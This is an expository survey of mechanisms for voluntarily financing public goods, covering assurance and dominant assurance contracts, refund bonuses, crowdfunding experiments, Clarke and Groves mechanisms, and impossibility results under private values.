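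The result relies on people knowing each other's values and trusting each other to reason through these steps. It also fails if the group can buy more than one unit. Suppose each of two neighbors values a first streetlight at 100 and a second at 70. The first costs 100, and the second costs another 130. The neighbors should buy both, since together they value the second at 140. But if they pledge 230, at least one is paying 115 or more. If she cuts her pledge by 100, the remaining 130 still buys the first light. She saves 100 and loses only the second light, which is worth 70 to her.

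Bagnoli and Lipman's remedy is to collect for one streetlight at a time and stop as soon as a round falls short. In the second round, each neighbor might pay 65 toward the 130, and withholding any of it would cancel the second light. Every round is again all-or-nothing, although the proof needs stronger assumptions about how people reason. Ashby and Brook might light their road the same way, with a separate collection for each stretch.

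### Paying people when the project fails

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, distinguishes two reasons why people don't contribute. In his example, a town needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood, and a lower dike is useless. Someone may refuse to help because she fears too few others will help and her work will be wasted, or because she expects the others to build the dike without her.

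Under an assurance contract, nobody has to do anything unless enough people sign, so signers don't risk contributing to a project that fails for lack of support. If the mayor starts work only when everyone signs, nobody can benefit from the dike without contributing. But people who expect others to refuse still have no reason to sign. Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria for a town of 25 people, and the town builds the dike in only one of them.

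Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract, in which an organizer sets a price, a required number of signatures, and a payment that signers receive if too few people sign.

Suppose ten people each value a project at 15, and the project costs 100. The organizer charges each person 11, requires all ten to sign, and pays each signer 1 if the contract fails. The middle columns of the table show what one person gains, depending on how many of the others sign.

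| Others who sign | Sign (ten needed, price 11) | Refuse (ten needed, price 11) | Sign (nine needed, price 12) | Refuse (nine needed, price 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 or fewer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When all ten signatures are necessary, signing is better whatever the others do. So everyone signs, the organizer collects 110 and keeps 10, and nobody receives the failure payment. That payment can be tiny, since it only has to give people a reason to sign when they expect others to refuse.

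The last two columns show what happens if nine signatures are enough. Nine payments of 11 would fall 1 short of the cost, so the organizer has to raise the price, here to 12. Signing is no longer dominant, because if the other nine all sign, the tenth person does better to refuse and enjoy the project for free. In every equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, exactly nine sign. The project still goes ahead, but one person rides free and the contract does not determine who.

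If all ten would like to be the one who doesn't sign, and none of them knows what the others will do, each might sign with the same probability. They are indifferent between signing and not signing when that probability is about 79%, and the contract then succeeds only about 35% of the time. The organizer would lose about 0.7 on average, so she wouldn't offer the contract if she expected this outcome. Tabarrok uses a similar argument to set aside this kind of equilibrium, but without a contract the group still doesn't get its project.

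Requiring everyone to sign is also best for the organizer. A monopolist would charge each signer almost 15 and keep nearly the whole gain of 50, leaving the signers barely better off than with no project. Tabarrok expects competition between organizers to push the price down toward 10.

The argument that signing is dominant assumes that the organizer makes only one offer. If one person refuses, the other nine still value the project at 135 in total, and the organizer could then offer them a new contract at 12 each. Someone who expects this can refuse the first contract and gain 15 instead of 4. Tabarrok leaves later rounds to future work, but notes that a failed first round would reveal exactly who had been willing to sign.

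The organizer must also know whom to include. If one of the ten values the project at only 5, she won't sign when she expects the other nine to. Her refusal makes the contract fail, and the organizer has to pay 1 to each of the others.

Recent work has adapted these contracts to other settings. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) studies a game with refunds in which money above the threshold improves the project, and proves that signing a certain contract before the game starts is a dominant strategy. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) applies the idea to open letters. People sign in private, and an administrator publishes the names only if enough people have signed to make it safe, and otherwise destroys the letter and the signatures. Privacy protects signers as a refund protects contributors, since nobody is exposed as one of a few supporters.

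### Bonuses that grow with the pledge

Tabarrok's contract charges everyone the same price, which doesn't suit villages that value a bridge differently. In 2014, Robertas Zubrickas proposed a version in which people choose how much to pledge. If the campaign fails, they get their money back and share a bonus pool in proportion to their pledges.

Damle and colleagues set out the mathematics. Let $T$ be the target and $B$ the bonus pool. Suppose that the pledges add up to exactly $T$ and that agent $i$ has pledged $x_i$. If she withdraws a tiny part of her pledge, the project fails and she gets a bonus of about $\frac{x_i}{T}B$. So she leaves her pledge in place only if

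$$v_i - x_i \ge \frac{x_i}{T}B, \quad\text{which means}\quad x_i \le \frac{T}{T+B}\,v_i.$$

This is a participation constraint with an outside option worth more than the endowment, because contributors now receive a bonus if the project fails. A larger bonus pool therefore lowers the amount the organizer can collect. The table shows the limits for the bridge that costs 90.

| Bonus pool | Ashby pays at most | Brook pays at most | Combe pays at most | Total |
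|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 120 |
| 15 | 51.4 | 42.9 | 8.6 | 102.9 |
| 30 | 45 | 37.5 | 7.5 | 90 |
| 40 | 41.5 | 34.6 | 6.9 | 83.1 |

With any bonus pool, nobody pledging is no longer an equilibrium, because a village that pledged 1 alone would collect the entire pool. If the pool is 15, the villages can still split the cost in many ways and may fail to agree on one. If it is 30, which equals the bridge's total value minus its cost, the only equilibrium is for each village to pay three quarters of what the bridge is worth to it. If it is 40, the villages would rather let the project fail and take the bonuses.

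So the organizer must know the bridge's total value, though not each village's, and must have the bonus pool available even though she won't pay it out in equilibrium. *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) likewise finds that the project always goes ahead in equilibrium if the pool is no larger than the project's net value.

### Limited budgets and competing campaigns

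The bonus can backfire if some people are short of money. Suppose the pool is 30 but Combe has only 2 to spend. Ashby and Brook would have to pay 88, but their limits add up to 82.5, so at least one of them would rather hold back and collect a bonus. Yet as long as the campaign is failing, each can increase its bonus by pledging more, so they keep raising their pledges until the total is just short of the target. There is no equilibrium, however rich Ashby and Brook are.

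Damle and colleagues show that this can happen with several projects even if the group has enough money for all of them. But if everyone can afford her limit for every project, the group funds them all in equilibrium.

When the group cannot afford every project, bonuses can also draw money away from the best ones. Suppose two households have 5 each. A play area costs 10 and is worth 8 to each household. A pergola also costs 10 and is worth 11 to the first household and 1 to the second. The play area is the better choice, with a total gain of 6 compared with 2 for the pergola. Each campaign has a bonus pool equal to its project's total gain.

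If both households pledge everything to the play area, each gains 3. But if the first household moves 0.1 of its pledge to the pergola, the play area falls just short of its target and isn't built. The household then gets about 2.97 from the play area's pool and, as the pergola's only supporter, the pergola's entire pool of 2, for a total gain of about 4.97.

Damle and colleagues prove that no bonus scheme that rewards larger pledges can rule out such problems. They also show that finding a person's most profitable deviation is NP-hard, which might protect some campaigns. But finding a profitable one can be easy, as in the example of the two households.

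### Refunds and seed money in practice

Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, ran 45 sessions of ten students each at two Canadian universities. Each student had 10 tokens per round and could give some toward a group target. If the group reached the target, everyone received a reward. Most sessions lasted 25 rounds.

Refunds made the most difference when the target was high. The table covers the seven sessions in which the group needed 75 of its 100 tokens and the students could give any amount. Two sessions had refunds at the lowest reward.

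| Reward for each student | Average total in the last five rounds, no refund | Rounds that succeeded, no refund | Average total in the last five rounds, refund | Rounds that succeeded, refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 2 | 73.8 and 65.9 | 2 and 3 |
| 22.5 | 31.1 | 0 | 72.2 | 10 |
| 32.5 | 3.6 | 4 | 75.7 | 9 |

Without refunds, giving mostly collapsed. With refunds, the groups stayed close to the target but still missed it in most rounds. This might be expected if each person wanted the project but preferred that someone else pay the last few tokens. Bagnoli and Lipman's theory predicts the high pledges but not the repeated near misses.

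*Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2010) reports an experiment in which people played only once. Thresholds imposed from outside were ineffective at best and often counterproductive, across a range of thresholds and refund rates. Like most people who receive a fundraising letter, the subjects had no earlier rounds from which to learn what others would do.

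List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested refund offers in a mail fundraising campaign. They wrote to 3,000 households in central Florida on behalf of a new university research center that needed computers costing $3,000 each. They divided the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to fund one computer. The letters varied in how much of the price the center already had and in whether it would refund gifts if the group missed its target.

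| Money already raised | Still needed | Gifts, no refund | Gifts, refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,700 | $202 | $379 |
| 33% | $2,000 | $805 | $863 |
| 67% | $1,000 | $1,485 | $1,775 |

Seed money increased giving far more than refunds did. Groups told that 67% of the price was already covered gave nearly six times as much as groups told 10%, because more people gave and the gifts were larger. Refunds increased giving by 21% overall. They made gifts larger but had no clear effect on the number of donors.

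The center returned the checks from the two refund groups that missed their targets, as promised. As a result, it kept only 1,775 dollars from the three refund groups, compared with 2,492 dollars from the others. The comparison probably understates the value of a refund to donors, because donors in the other groups weren't risking a total waste of their gifts. The center had promised to spend their money on its running costs if they missed their targets.

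The experiment provides little evidence about whether being indispensable makes people give. In the most successful group, gifts exceeded the target by 775 dollars and the largest gift was 250 dollars, so any one donor could have kept her money and the center would still have bought the computer. The donors couldn't know this when they wrote their checks, and the letter said that extra money would go to the center's other needs.

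In laboratory experiments reported in *Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good*, Marks and Croson found that groups reached a Nash equilibrium significantly more often when contributions above the threshold were lost than when the excess was refunded or spent on more of the public good.

### Bonuses in the laboratory

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested bonuses with 280 students at Purdue University. Groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 for a project worth between 20 and 100 to each member. Each student knew only her own value, but every project was worth much more to the group than it cost. Students could pledge as often as they liked, saw each other's pledges immediately, and couldn't take a pledge back. Two campaigns always ran at the same time, with different bonus rules, and a group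 could fund both.

All campaigns offered refunds. In some, students also got a bonus of 20% of their pledges if the campaign failed. In others, only pledges from the first minute earned the bonus.

| | No bonus | 20% bonus | 20% bonus, first minute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that succeeded | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 154 of 230 (67.0%) |
| Average shortfall of those that failed | 86 | 29 | 50 |
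| Campaigns that one student could profitably have completed | 111 | 206 | 205 |
| Average bonuses paid per campaign | 0 | 21 | 13 |

Both bonuses led to significantly more successful campaigns than no bonus, though the difference between the two was not significant. The effect depended on the size of the bonus. When the researchers cut the early bonus to 10%, only 49% of campaigns succeeded.

The third row of the table counts the campaigns in which, at some point, at least one student would have gained by paying everything still missing. At least a third of these campaigns failed anyway when there was no bonus or when the bonus lasted the full two minutes, and at least a quarter failed with the early bonus. Students apparently waited for someone else to pay, sometimes until it was too late. So the threat that a project will be cancelled if someone holds back can be real even when somebody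 else would profit from rescuing it, at least with a strict deadline.

Waiting also explains why the early bonus seemed to work better. When pledges could earn a bonus until the end, half of the campaigns that came within one student's reach got there only in the last ten seconds. With the early bonus, half got there within 58 seconds, which left time to finish.

The 20% bonus could pay at most 60, much less than the bonus that leaves a single equilibrium in Zubrickas's theory. That bonus would have been about 300, because the projects were worth about 600 on average and cost 300. With the smaller bonus, the students still had to work out how to divide the cost.

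Bonuses cost the organizer money when campaigns fail. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas calculate her profit if she asked for 300 for a project that cost her 273. On average, she would make 15.4 per campaign with no bonus, 3.1 with the full bonus and 16.4 with the early one. The early bonus therefore roughly covered its own cost, and many more projects were funded than without a bonus.

The students were more likely to make their first pledge to a campaign with an early bonus than to one without. This suggests that a bonus may draw some money away from a competing campaign, although the type of bonus on the competing campaign usually had no significant effect on success.

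A bonus may also signal a project's quality. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024, final version 2025), in *Signaling Quality*, argue that entrepreneurs with strong projects are more willing to offer bonuses because they are less likely to have to pay them. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) repeats the experiment with language models as subjects and describes the design. Two inventors knew whether their own inventions were good, but the two investors did not. If only one investor put a dollar into an invention, she got it back, plus a one-dollar bonus if the campaign offered one.

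Investors were significantly more likely to back inventors who chose to offer a bonus than those who were required to offer one, according to Marginal Revolution's *Signaling Quality in Crowdfunding Projects with Refund Bonuses* (2024). So some of the benefit of bonuses in a real market might disappear if a platform made them compulsory.

A higher threshold can reassure people in a similar way, since a project that needs many supporters goes ahead only if many others also think it is good. But in a large online experiment, Amir, Hoter and Koren (2025), in *Strategic Behavior in Crowdfunding*, gave each participant a private hint about a project's quality and found that raising the required share of participants from 50% to 80% made people with a favorable hint more likely to stay out, with an odds ratio of about 3.3. This is the opposite of what theory predicts, and Amir and colleagues suggest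 that the participants may have found the reasoning too difficult.

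## Private values and the limits of voluntary finance

Bagnoli and Lipman's two neighbors each know what the streetlight is worth to the other. If each knew only her own value, a neighbor who badly wanted the light would have a reason to pretend she hardly wants it.

A group would like a mechanism that builds a project exactly when it is worth its cost, makes honest reporting worthwhile, leaves nobody worse off than with no project, and collects the full cost. In general, it cannot have all four. In the villages' case, a mechanism with the first three properties could raise at most 52 toward a bridge that cost 90. To see how large such a shortfall is and what reduces it, we need to work out how much revenue the mechanism gives up to make honest reporting worthwhile.

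### The price of an honest report

Theodore Groves's solution, published in 1973, was to give each agent the whole group's gain. The bridge is worth 60 to Ashby, 50 to Brook and 10 to Combe, and it costs 90, so building it produces a gain of 30. If the villages build it, each pays the cost minus the value that the others report. Ashby pays 90 − 60 = 30, Brook pays 90 − 70 = 20, and Combe, whose neighbors value the bridge at 110, receives 20. Each village ends up 30 better off.

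A village cannot lower its payment by lying, because its report affects only whether the bridge goes ahead. Ashby wants the bridge if its value is more than 30, which is exactly when the three villages' values add up to more than 90. So an honest report always gets Ashby the decision it wants.

The bridge produces a total gain of 30, but the mechanism gives that full amount to each of the three villages. Their payments therefore total only 30 + 20 − 20 = 30, which is 60 less than the bridge costs.

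To recover some of this, the mechanism can add a participation charge to each bill. The charge may depend on the others' reports but not on the agent's own, so she still has no reason to lie. Let $K$ be the cost, $v_i$ agent $i$'s value, $h_i$ her participation charge, and $G = \max(0, \sum_i v_i - K)$ the group's gain. She pays $h_i$ if there is no project, and

$$x_i = h_i + K - \sum_{j \ne i} v_j$$

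if there is one. Either way, her utility is $G - h_i$. The utilities of all $n$ agents add up to $nG - \sum_i h_i$, but the project produces only $G$, so somebody has to supply the difference:

$$\text{deficit} = (n-1)\,G - \sum_i h_i.$$

Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026) apply this formula to markets, partnerships and public goods in *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade*. If values can lie anywhere in an interval, every efficient, strategyproof mechanism uses the formula, a result they credit to Green, Laffont and Holmström. The designer can therefore choose only the charges.

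The participation constraint limits them. The agent with the most reason to refuse is one who places no value on the project. Her utility is $G_{-i} - h_i$, where $G_{-i} = \max(0, \sum_{j \ne i} v_j - K)$ is the gain from the project without counting her value. So the most the mechanism can charge, if the alternative is no project, is

- ex post: $h_i \le G_{-i}$, whatever the others report;
- interim: $E[h_i] \le E[G_{-i}]$;
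- ex ante: $E[h_i] \le E[G]$, because she does not yet know whether her value will be high or low.

Edward Clarke's 1971 rule sets each village's charge at the ex post limit. Ashby and Brook would gain 20 from building the bridge without Combe, so Combe's charge is 20, which brings its payment to 0. The charges for Ashby and Brook are 0, because in each case the other two villages would not build the bridge alone. The villages pay 50 in total, leaving a deficit of 40.

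Clarke's rule has a good reputation because it works well when the money is already there. Suppose a town has the funds and only needs to choose between a hall and a pool, both of which everybody likes to some degree. A resident pays only if her report changes the choice, and she pays no more than the change is worth to her. Nobody loses, and there is no deficit. These two goals conflict when the mechanism also has to raise the money.

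### Two neighbors and a streetlight

Two neighbors, Dora and Emil, are thinking of buying a streetlight that costs 1 (in thousands of euros, say). Each values it at some amount between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely, and the two values are independent.

Dora and Emil should buy the light if their values add up to at least 1, which happens half the time, so the expected cost is 1/2. If Dora's value is $v$, they buy with probability $v$, since Emil's value must be at least $1 - v$. When they buy, the gain is $v/2$ on average. The expected gain is therefore $v^2/2$ for a given $v$, and 1/6 on average over all $v$.

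Neither neighbor would ever gain by buying the light alone, so $G_{-i}$ is 0 and the charges can bring in nothing on average. Under Clarke's rule, Dora pays 1 minus Emil's value whenever they buy. Her average payment is

$$E[v(1-v)] = \tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac16,$$

where $v$ is now Emil's value. Emil pays the same on average. Together they bring in 1/3 toward an expected cost of 1/2. The deficit of 1/6 is as large as the whole expected gain from the light. If their values are 0.8 and 0.7, for example, they pay 0.3 and 0.2, and both the gain and the deficit are 0.5.

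It does not help to ask only that honesty pay on average, given what each neighbor believes about the other:

1. An efficient mechanism gives Dora the light with probability $v$ if her value is $v$.
2. She could claim a slightly lower value, $v - \varepsilon$. She would then face the same odds and payments as someone who really has that value, but the light would be worth $\varepsilon$ more to her. So an honest Dora must expect to gain at least $\varepsilon(v - \varepsilon)$ more than that person.
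3. Adding up these small steps from 0 to $v$, she must expect to gain at least $v^2/2$ more than someone with a value of 0.
4. Someone with a value of 0 must expect to gain at least 0, or she would refuse to take part.
5. So Dora's gain is at least 1/6 on average, and so is Emil's. They need 1/3 between them, but the light produces only 1/6.

### Agreeing before anyone knows her value

If Dora and Emil can commit themselves before they know their values, step 4 no longer applies. Suppose they agree that each will pay half the cost if they buy the light, and that a neighbor whose report changes the decision will also pay an amount equal to the other's loss from the change. This is Clarke's rule again, except that it now uses each neighbor's value minus half the cost.

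Suppose Dora values the project at 0.9 and Emil values it at 0.2. If each pays half the cost of 1, Dora gains 0.4 and Emil loses 0.3. Her gain exceeds his loss, so they buy it. They would not have bought it without Dora's report, so she pays an extra 0.3, the amount Emil loses. Dora pays 0.8 in total and Emil pays 0.5, which together is 0.3 more than the cost.

This scheme is strategyproof and never runs a deficit, since the shares cover the cost and the extra payments only add to them. Before the neighbors know their values, each expects to gain 1/24, so both are willing to sign. But once Emil knows that his value is 0.2, he would rather have no scheme.

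In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a way to eliminate the leftover money. Each neighbor still owes half the cost, but also receives a bonus from the other, equal to the average net benefit that her report brings the other. For a report of $v$, this bonus is $(v - v^2)/2$. Dora's bonus is 0.045 and Emil's is 0.08, so Dora pays 0.535 and Emil pays 0.465, for a total of exactly 1. However, reporting truthfully is now best for Dora only if she expects Emil to be truthful too and has the right idea of how likely his possible values are.

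| Scheme | Money left over, on average | Expected gain of a neighbor with value $v$ | Who would refuse once she knew her value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke's rule, no shares | −1/6 | $v^2/2$ | Nobody |
| Clarke's rule, equal shares | 1/12 | $v^2/2 - 1/8$ | Anyone below 0.5 |
| D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet | 0 | $v^2/2 - 1/12$ | Anyone below about 0.41 |

The expected gains differ only by a constant, which can be at most −1/12 if the budget is to balance. A neighbor who has no use for the light therefore loses at least 1/12 on average.

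Le and colleagues generalize the scheme with equal shares to groups of any size. If the agents' average values $\mu_i$ add up to at least $K$, there is an efficient, strategyproof mechanism that everyone would accept ex ante and that never runs a deficit. It charges each agent the gain that the group would make if her value were exactly average:

$$h_i = \max\Big(0,\; \mu_i + \sum_{j \ne i} v_j - K\Big).$$

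The proof has two parts. First, the charge does not exceed the ex ante limit $E[G]$. The group does at least as well with her actual value, which varies, as it would if her value were always average, because it can turn the project down when her value is low. Second, the charges cover the deficit. If the project is not worth building, $G$ is 0 and the charges are at least 0. If it is, they add up to at least

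$$(n-1)\sum_i v_i + \sum_i \mu_i - nK \;\ge\; (n-1)\,G.$$

In 2011, Felix Bierbrauer studied whether people would give up the interim participation constraint, which is their right to refuse a public project after learning how much they value it. In his model, the designer can pocket part of the project's revenue. According to Grüner, he found that people will give up this right only if the designer is benevolent enough. People who write their own rules have less to fear than people whose rules are written by a corrupt official.

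### If a sponsor covers the deficit

A sponsor who wants the neighbors to buy the light whenever it is worth its cost, without making either worse off at the interim stage, must expect to pay 1/6. She may also care about the most she could lose. Under Clarke's rule without shares, she pays the full cost when both values are 1, because neither neighbor pays anything.

Le and colleagues look for the efficient, strategyproof mechanism with the smallest worst-case deficit. For the streetlight, this is the equal-shares scheme plus a fixed payment of 1/8 from the sponsor to each neighbor. A neighbor with value $v$ then expects to gain $v^2/2$, so nobody refuses to take part. The deficit still averages 1/6 but never exceeds 1/4.

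No other such mechanism can guarantee a deficit below 1/4. Suppose Dora's and Emil's values were always equal, with each distributed as before. Each person's charge depends only on the other's report, so the average charges would not change, and their sum would still be at most 0. But the expected gain from the light would rise from 1/6 to 1/4, because high values would always occur together. The average deficit would therefore be at least 1/4, so the deficit must be at least 1/4 for some pair of values.

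Le and colleagues prove that the same reasoning gives the exact answer for larger groups. One chooses the hypothetical dependence among values that maximizes the expected gain, provided that the remaining values are independent whenever any one agent is left out.

The method also shows that an ex ante agreement can still run a deficit. If the light cost 1.5, more than the sum of the neighbors' average values, the expected gain would be 1/48 and the charges could raise at most 1/24. If the neighbors' values always coincided, the expected gain would be 1/16, so a sponsor would need a reserve of at least 1/48 to cover the difference.

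With the weaker kind of honesty, the sponsor can fix her cost at exactly 1/6 by using d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's scheme and giving each neighbor 1/12.

### Doing without a sponsor

If nobody will cover the deficit and people can refuse once they know their values, the group has to pass up some worthwhile projects. Suppose Dora and Emil buy the light only if their values add up to at least $t$, where $t$ is between 1 and 2. By the same reasoning as before, honesty and participation require an average gain of at least $(2-t)^3/6$ for each of them. The light produces

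$$\frac{(2-t)^2}{2} - \frac{(2-t)^3}{3},$$

and a provider can keep whatever is left.

| Buy if the values total at least | How often they buy | Expected gain from the light | Needed by the neighbors | Left for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.167 | 0.333 | −0.167 |
| 1.25 | 28% | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 12.5% | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.042 |

A threshold of 1.25 is the best that the neighbors can do without a sponsor. It costs them about a sixth of the possible gain. They don't need a complicated mechanism to get there, because the all-or-nothing pledges with refunds that Bagnoli and Lipman studied can do it. Suppose they buy if the pledges add up to at least 1 and split any excess equally. If Emil pledges 1/12 plus two thirds of his value, Dora does best to follow the same formula, and their pledges reach 1 exactly when their values reach 1.25. (There are worse equilibria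 too, including one in which neither pledges anything.)

A provider who wants to maximize profit would choose 1.5. Güth and Hellwig (1986) studied such a monopolist in *The Private Supply of a Public Good*, when economists had written a great deal about getting people to reveal their preferences but little about who would supply the good. Their main finding, restated in *Competition versus Monopoly in the Supply of Public Goods* (1986), is that the monopolist makes the good artificially scarce, just as with a private good. Competition between providers can lead to an efficient supply, but need not, because Güth and Hellwig's competition game has several equilibria.

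Güth and Hellwig's work also changed how economists saw d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's 1979 result, which took participation for granted or assumed that people decide on it ex ante, before learning their own valuations. Grüner credits Güth and Hellwig with proving the impossibility result for public goods when people can refuse to participate, a counterpart to the theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 for a buyer and a seller.

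The conflict disappears if everyone's lowest possible value covers her share of the cost. If Dora and Emil could never value the light below 0.5, they could always buy it and pay 0.5 each without reporting their values.

### One report among thousands

Larger groups lose much more than a sixth of the gain. Suppose a park costs 1 per household. Each household values it at either 3 or 0, with equal chances and independently of the others. The average value is 1.5, so the park is almost certainly worth building if there are many households. But consider any scheme that covers its costs on average and that nobody would refuse at the interim stage:

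1. A household that values the park at 0 will not pay anything on average.
2. A household that values it at 3 can claim 0, pay nothing and enjoy the park if the others get it built. All it loses is the extra chance of a park that an honest report would bring. Call this chance $d$. The household will pay at most $3d$.
3. Since half of the households have a value of 3, the average payment per household is at most $1.5d$.
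4. The cost per household is 1 if they build the park, so the probability that they build it is at most $1.5d$.
5. One report matters only if the others are exactly at the tipping point. With 101 households, that happens at most 8% of the time, which is the chance that exactly 50 of the other 100 value the park at 3.

| Households | How often the park is worth building | How often they can build it, at most |
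|---|---|---|
| 11 | 89% | 37% |
| 101 | More than 99.9% | 12% |
| 10,001 | Practically always | 1.2% |

Ledyard and Palfrey (1990), in *Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms*, use this argument to explain two earlier theorems. Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, models a firm that wants to open a polluting plant and has to compensate the residents. Each resident knows her own damage and can veto the plant. In a large town, a resident who exaggerates her damage hardly affects whether the plant opens, so the firm would have to pay nearly every resident as if she were badly harmed. Goldlücke and Schmitz (2018), building on Rob's model, note that the parties would reach the best outcome with complete information.

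Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that when a yes-or-no decision requires everyone's agreement and values are independent, the probability that the group agrees to a worthwhile proposal goes to zero as the group grows. The result holds for every mechanism that makes honesty worthwhile, that nobody would refuse, and that balances its budget, regardless of who designs it or for what goal.

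The theorems assume, among other things, that the lowest value is below the cost per person, since otherwise everyone could pay an equal share, and that the cost grows in proportion to the group. In the example, the most that the households will pay in total rises only in proportion to the square root of their number, from about 12 for 101 households to about 120 for 10,001. That is far too little for a park that costs 10,001. But a project with a fixed cost, such as a flood warning system that costs 50 no matter how many people hear it, gets easier to fund as the group grows.

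The inefficiency here comes entirely from the participation constraint. Ledyard and Palfrey show that without it, getting honest reports is hardly a problem in a large group, because the planner knows almost exactly how many people value the project highly. She can build the park and charge every household 1. (In their model, the group votes on whether to build, and a lottery can then decide who pays.) But half of the households then pay 1 for a park they have no use for, and the planner cannot exempt them without also exempting everyone who pretends to be one of them. This is a serious objection if the constraint was there because each household has a right to its endowment, and a weaker one if the same town decides on many projects and most households come out ahead over the years.

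### When values are related

Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong, since neighbors often like a park for the same reasons. In theory, correlation makes the planner's job much easier. Suppose the two housemates considering the sofa that costs 100 have similar tastes. A housemate who values the sofa at 80 thinks there is an 80% chance that the other does too, while one who values it at 30 thinks there is only a 20% chance that the other values it at 80.

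The mechanism charges each housemate the full value that she reports, but anyone who reports 30 must accept a bet. She wins 20 if the other reports 30 and loses 80 if the other reports 80. For a housemate who really values the sofa at 30, the bet is fair, because 0.8 × 20 = 0.2 × 80. A housemate who values it at 80 but reports 30 would expect to gain 40 from the lower charge and lose 60 on the bet, so she tells the truth. The housemates buy the sofa whenever it is worth buying, and their payments cover the cost.

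This works only if the planner knows exactly what the housemates believe about each other. It also violates the ex post constraint, since an honest housemate who values the sofa at 30 can lose 80. Such bets also require that money can flow both ways. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, models a plant that cannot collect money from residents whose damages are correlated, and finds a constraint similar to the one for independent damages.

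Yang and Yang (2025), in *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications*, avoid fragile bets by requiring the honesty and participation constraints to hold ex post, while the budget has to balance only on average. They allow any pattern of correlation and let one person's value depend on what another knows. The best mechanism always combines the reports into a score, builds if the score is above a high threshold, builds with some fixed probability if it is between that threshold and a lower one, and otherwise does not build.

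The sofa shows how this works. Suppose the housemates' values are independent again, with 80 and 30 equally likely.

| Values | Chance | Do they buy? | Payments if they buy | Budget if they buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 80 | 1/4 | Always | 42.5 each | −15 |
| 80 and 30 | 1/2 | 75% of the time | 80 and 30 | +10 |
| 30 and 30 | 1/4 | Never | | |

If they always bought the sofa when their values differed, someone with a value of 80 would be tempted to claim 30, so the mechanism could again charge only 30 each when both values were 80. If they instead buy it 75% of the time when their values differ, anyone who falsely claims 30 risks losing the sofa, and the mechanism can charge 42.5 each when both values are 80. A probability above 75% would cause a loss on average. The expected gain is 18.75 out of a possible 20.

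Yang and Yang show why one intermediate probability is enough. For agents to report honestly, a higher report must never make the project less likely. Any rule with this property is a mixture of rules that give a definite yes or no, each more lenient than the last. Because there is only one budget constraint, the best rule needs to mix at most two of them. In the example, these are a lenient rule that buys the sofa if at least one housemate values it at 80 and a strict rule that buys it only if both do.

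### A cautious provider

The results of Rob and of Mailath and Postlewaite assume that everyone knows how likely each value is. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, considers a firm that lacks this knowledge and maximizes its worst-case profit. Each agent has either a high or a low value and must be willing, ex post, to participate and to report that value honestly.

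Maximizing worst-case profit does not by itself narrow the choice of mechanism much, because worst-case profit can't be above 0, and a firm that never builds anything also achieves 0. So Kambhampati assumes that the firm also cares about the second-worst case, then the third-worst, and so on, which leaves exactly one mechanism.

Suppose a project costs 5 and each of ten agents values it at either 1 or 0. It is worth building if at least six value it at 1. But if the firm always built it in those cases, it would lose the most money when the project was most valuable. If all ten valued it at 1, no single report could stop the project, so nobody would pay and the firm would lose 5. To get people to pay, the firm has to make the chance of building depend on each report, so it builds less often when fewer people want the project.

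| Agents who value the project at 1 | Probability that the firm builds |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 0% |
| 6 | 2% |
| 7 | 8% |
| 8 | 22% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 | 100% |

These probabilities give the firm the same expected profit, about 0.02, whenever the project is worth building. Larger groups do even worse. With 100 agents and a cost of 50, the firm has less than a 0.1% chance of building even if 90 agents value the project at 1.

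The same kind of caution makes a seller of private goods efficient. Her worst cases are buyers with low values, so she won't turn them away to charge others more. With public goods, the firm's bad cases include those in which nearly everyone has a high value, and it protects itself against the bad cases at the expense of those in between. A provider who only needed to break even would have no reason to equalize profits like this, so the table describes one kind of firm, not voluntary finance in general.

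### Outcomes that nobody foresaw

All of these constraints assume that an agent can list what might happen, even if she doesn't know what will. Pram and Schipper (2025) drop this assumption in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*. In one example, a contractor knows that digging near a railway station can turn up an unexploded bomb from the Second World War, which would delay construction. The buyer hasn't thought of this, so she can't ask about it, and the contractor may prefer not to bring it up.

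Their mechanism works in rounds. Agents report their values, a mediator tells everyone about any possibilities the reports have raised, and the agents revise their reports until nobody has anything to add. Payments follow Clarke's rule, plus a reward, paid by the other agents, for an agent who alone brings the group to its final level of awareness. The outcome is efficient given everything that any of the agents knows, and the mechanism never runs a deficit.

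Participation is harder to guarantee. Pram and Schipper show that the ex post participation constraint holds for every outcome an agent anticipated when she joined. But she may regret joining if someone else raises a possibility she had missed, because she then has to help pay that person's reward. An agent who suspects she has overlooked something, but can't say what, may therefore refuse to join.

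## Changing what happens to those who refuse

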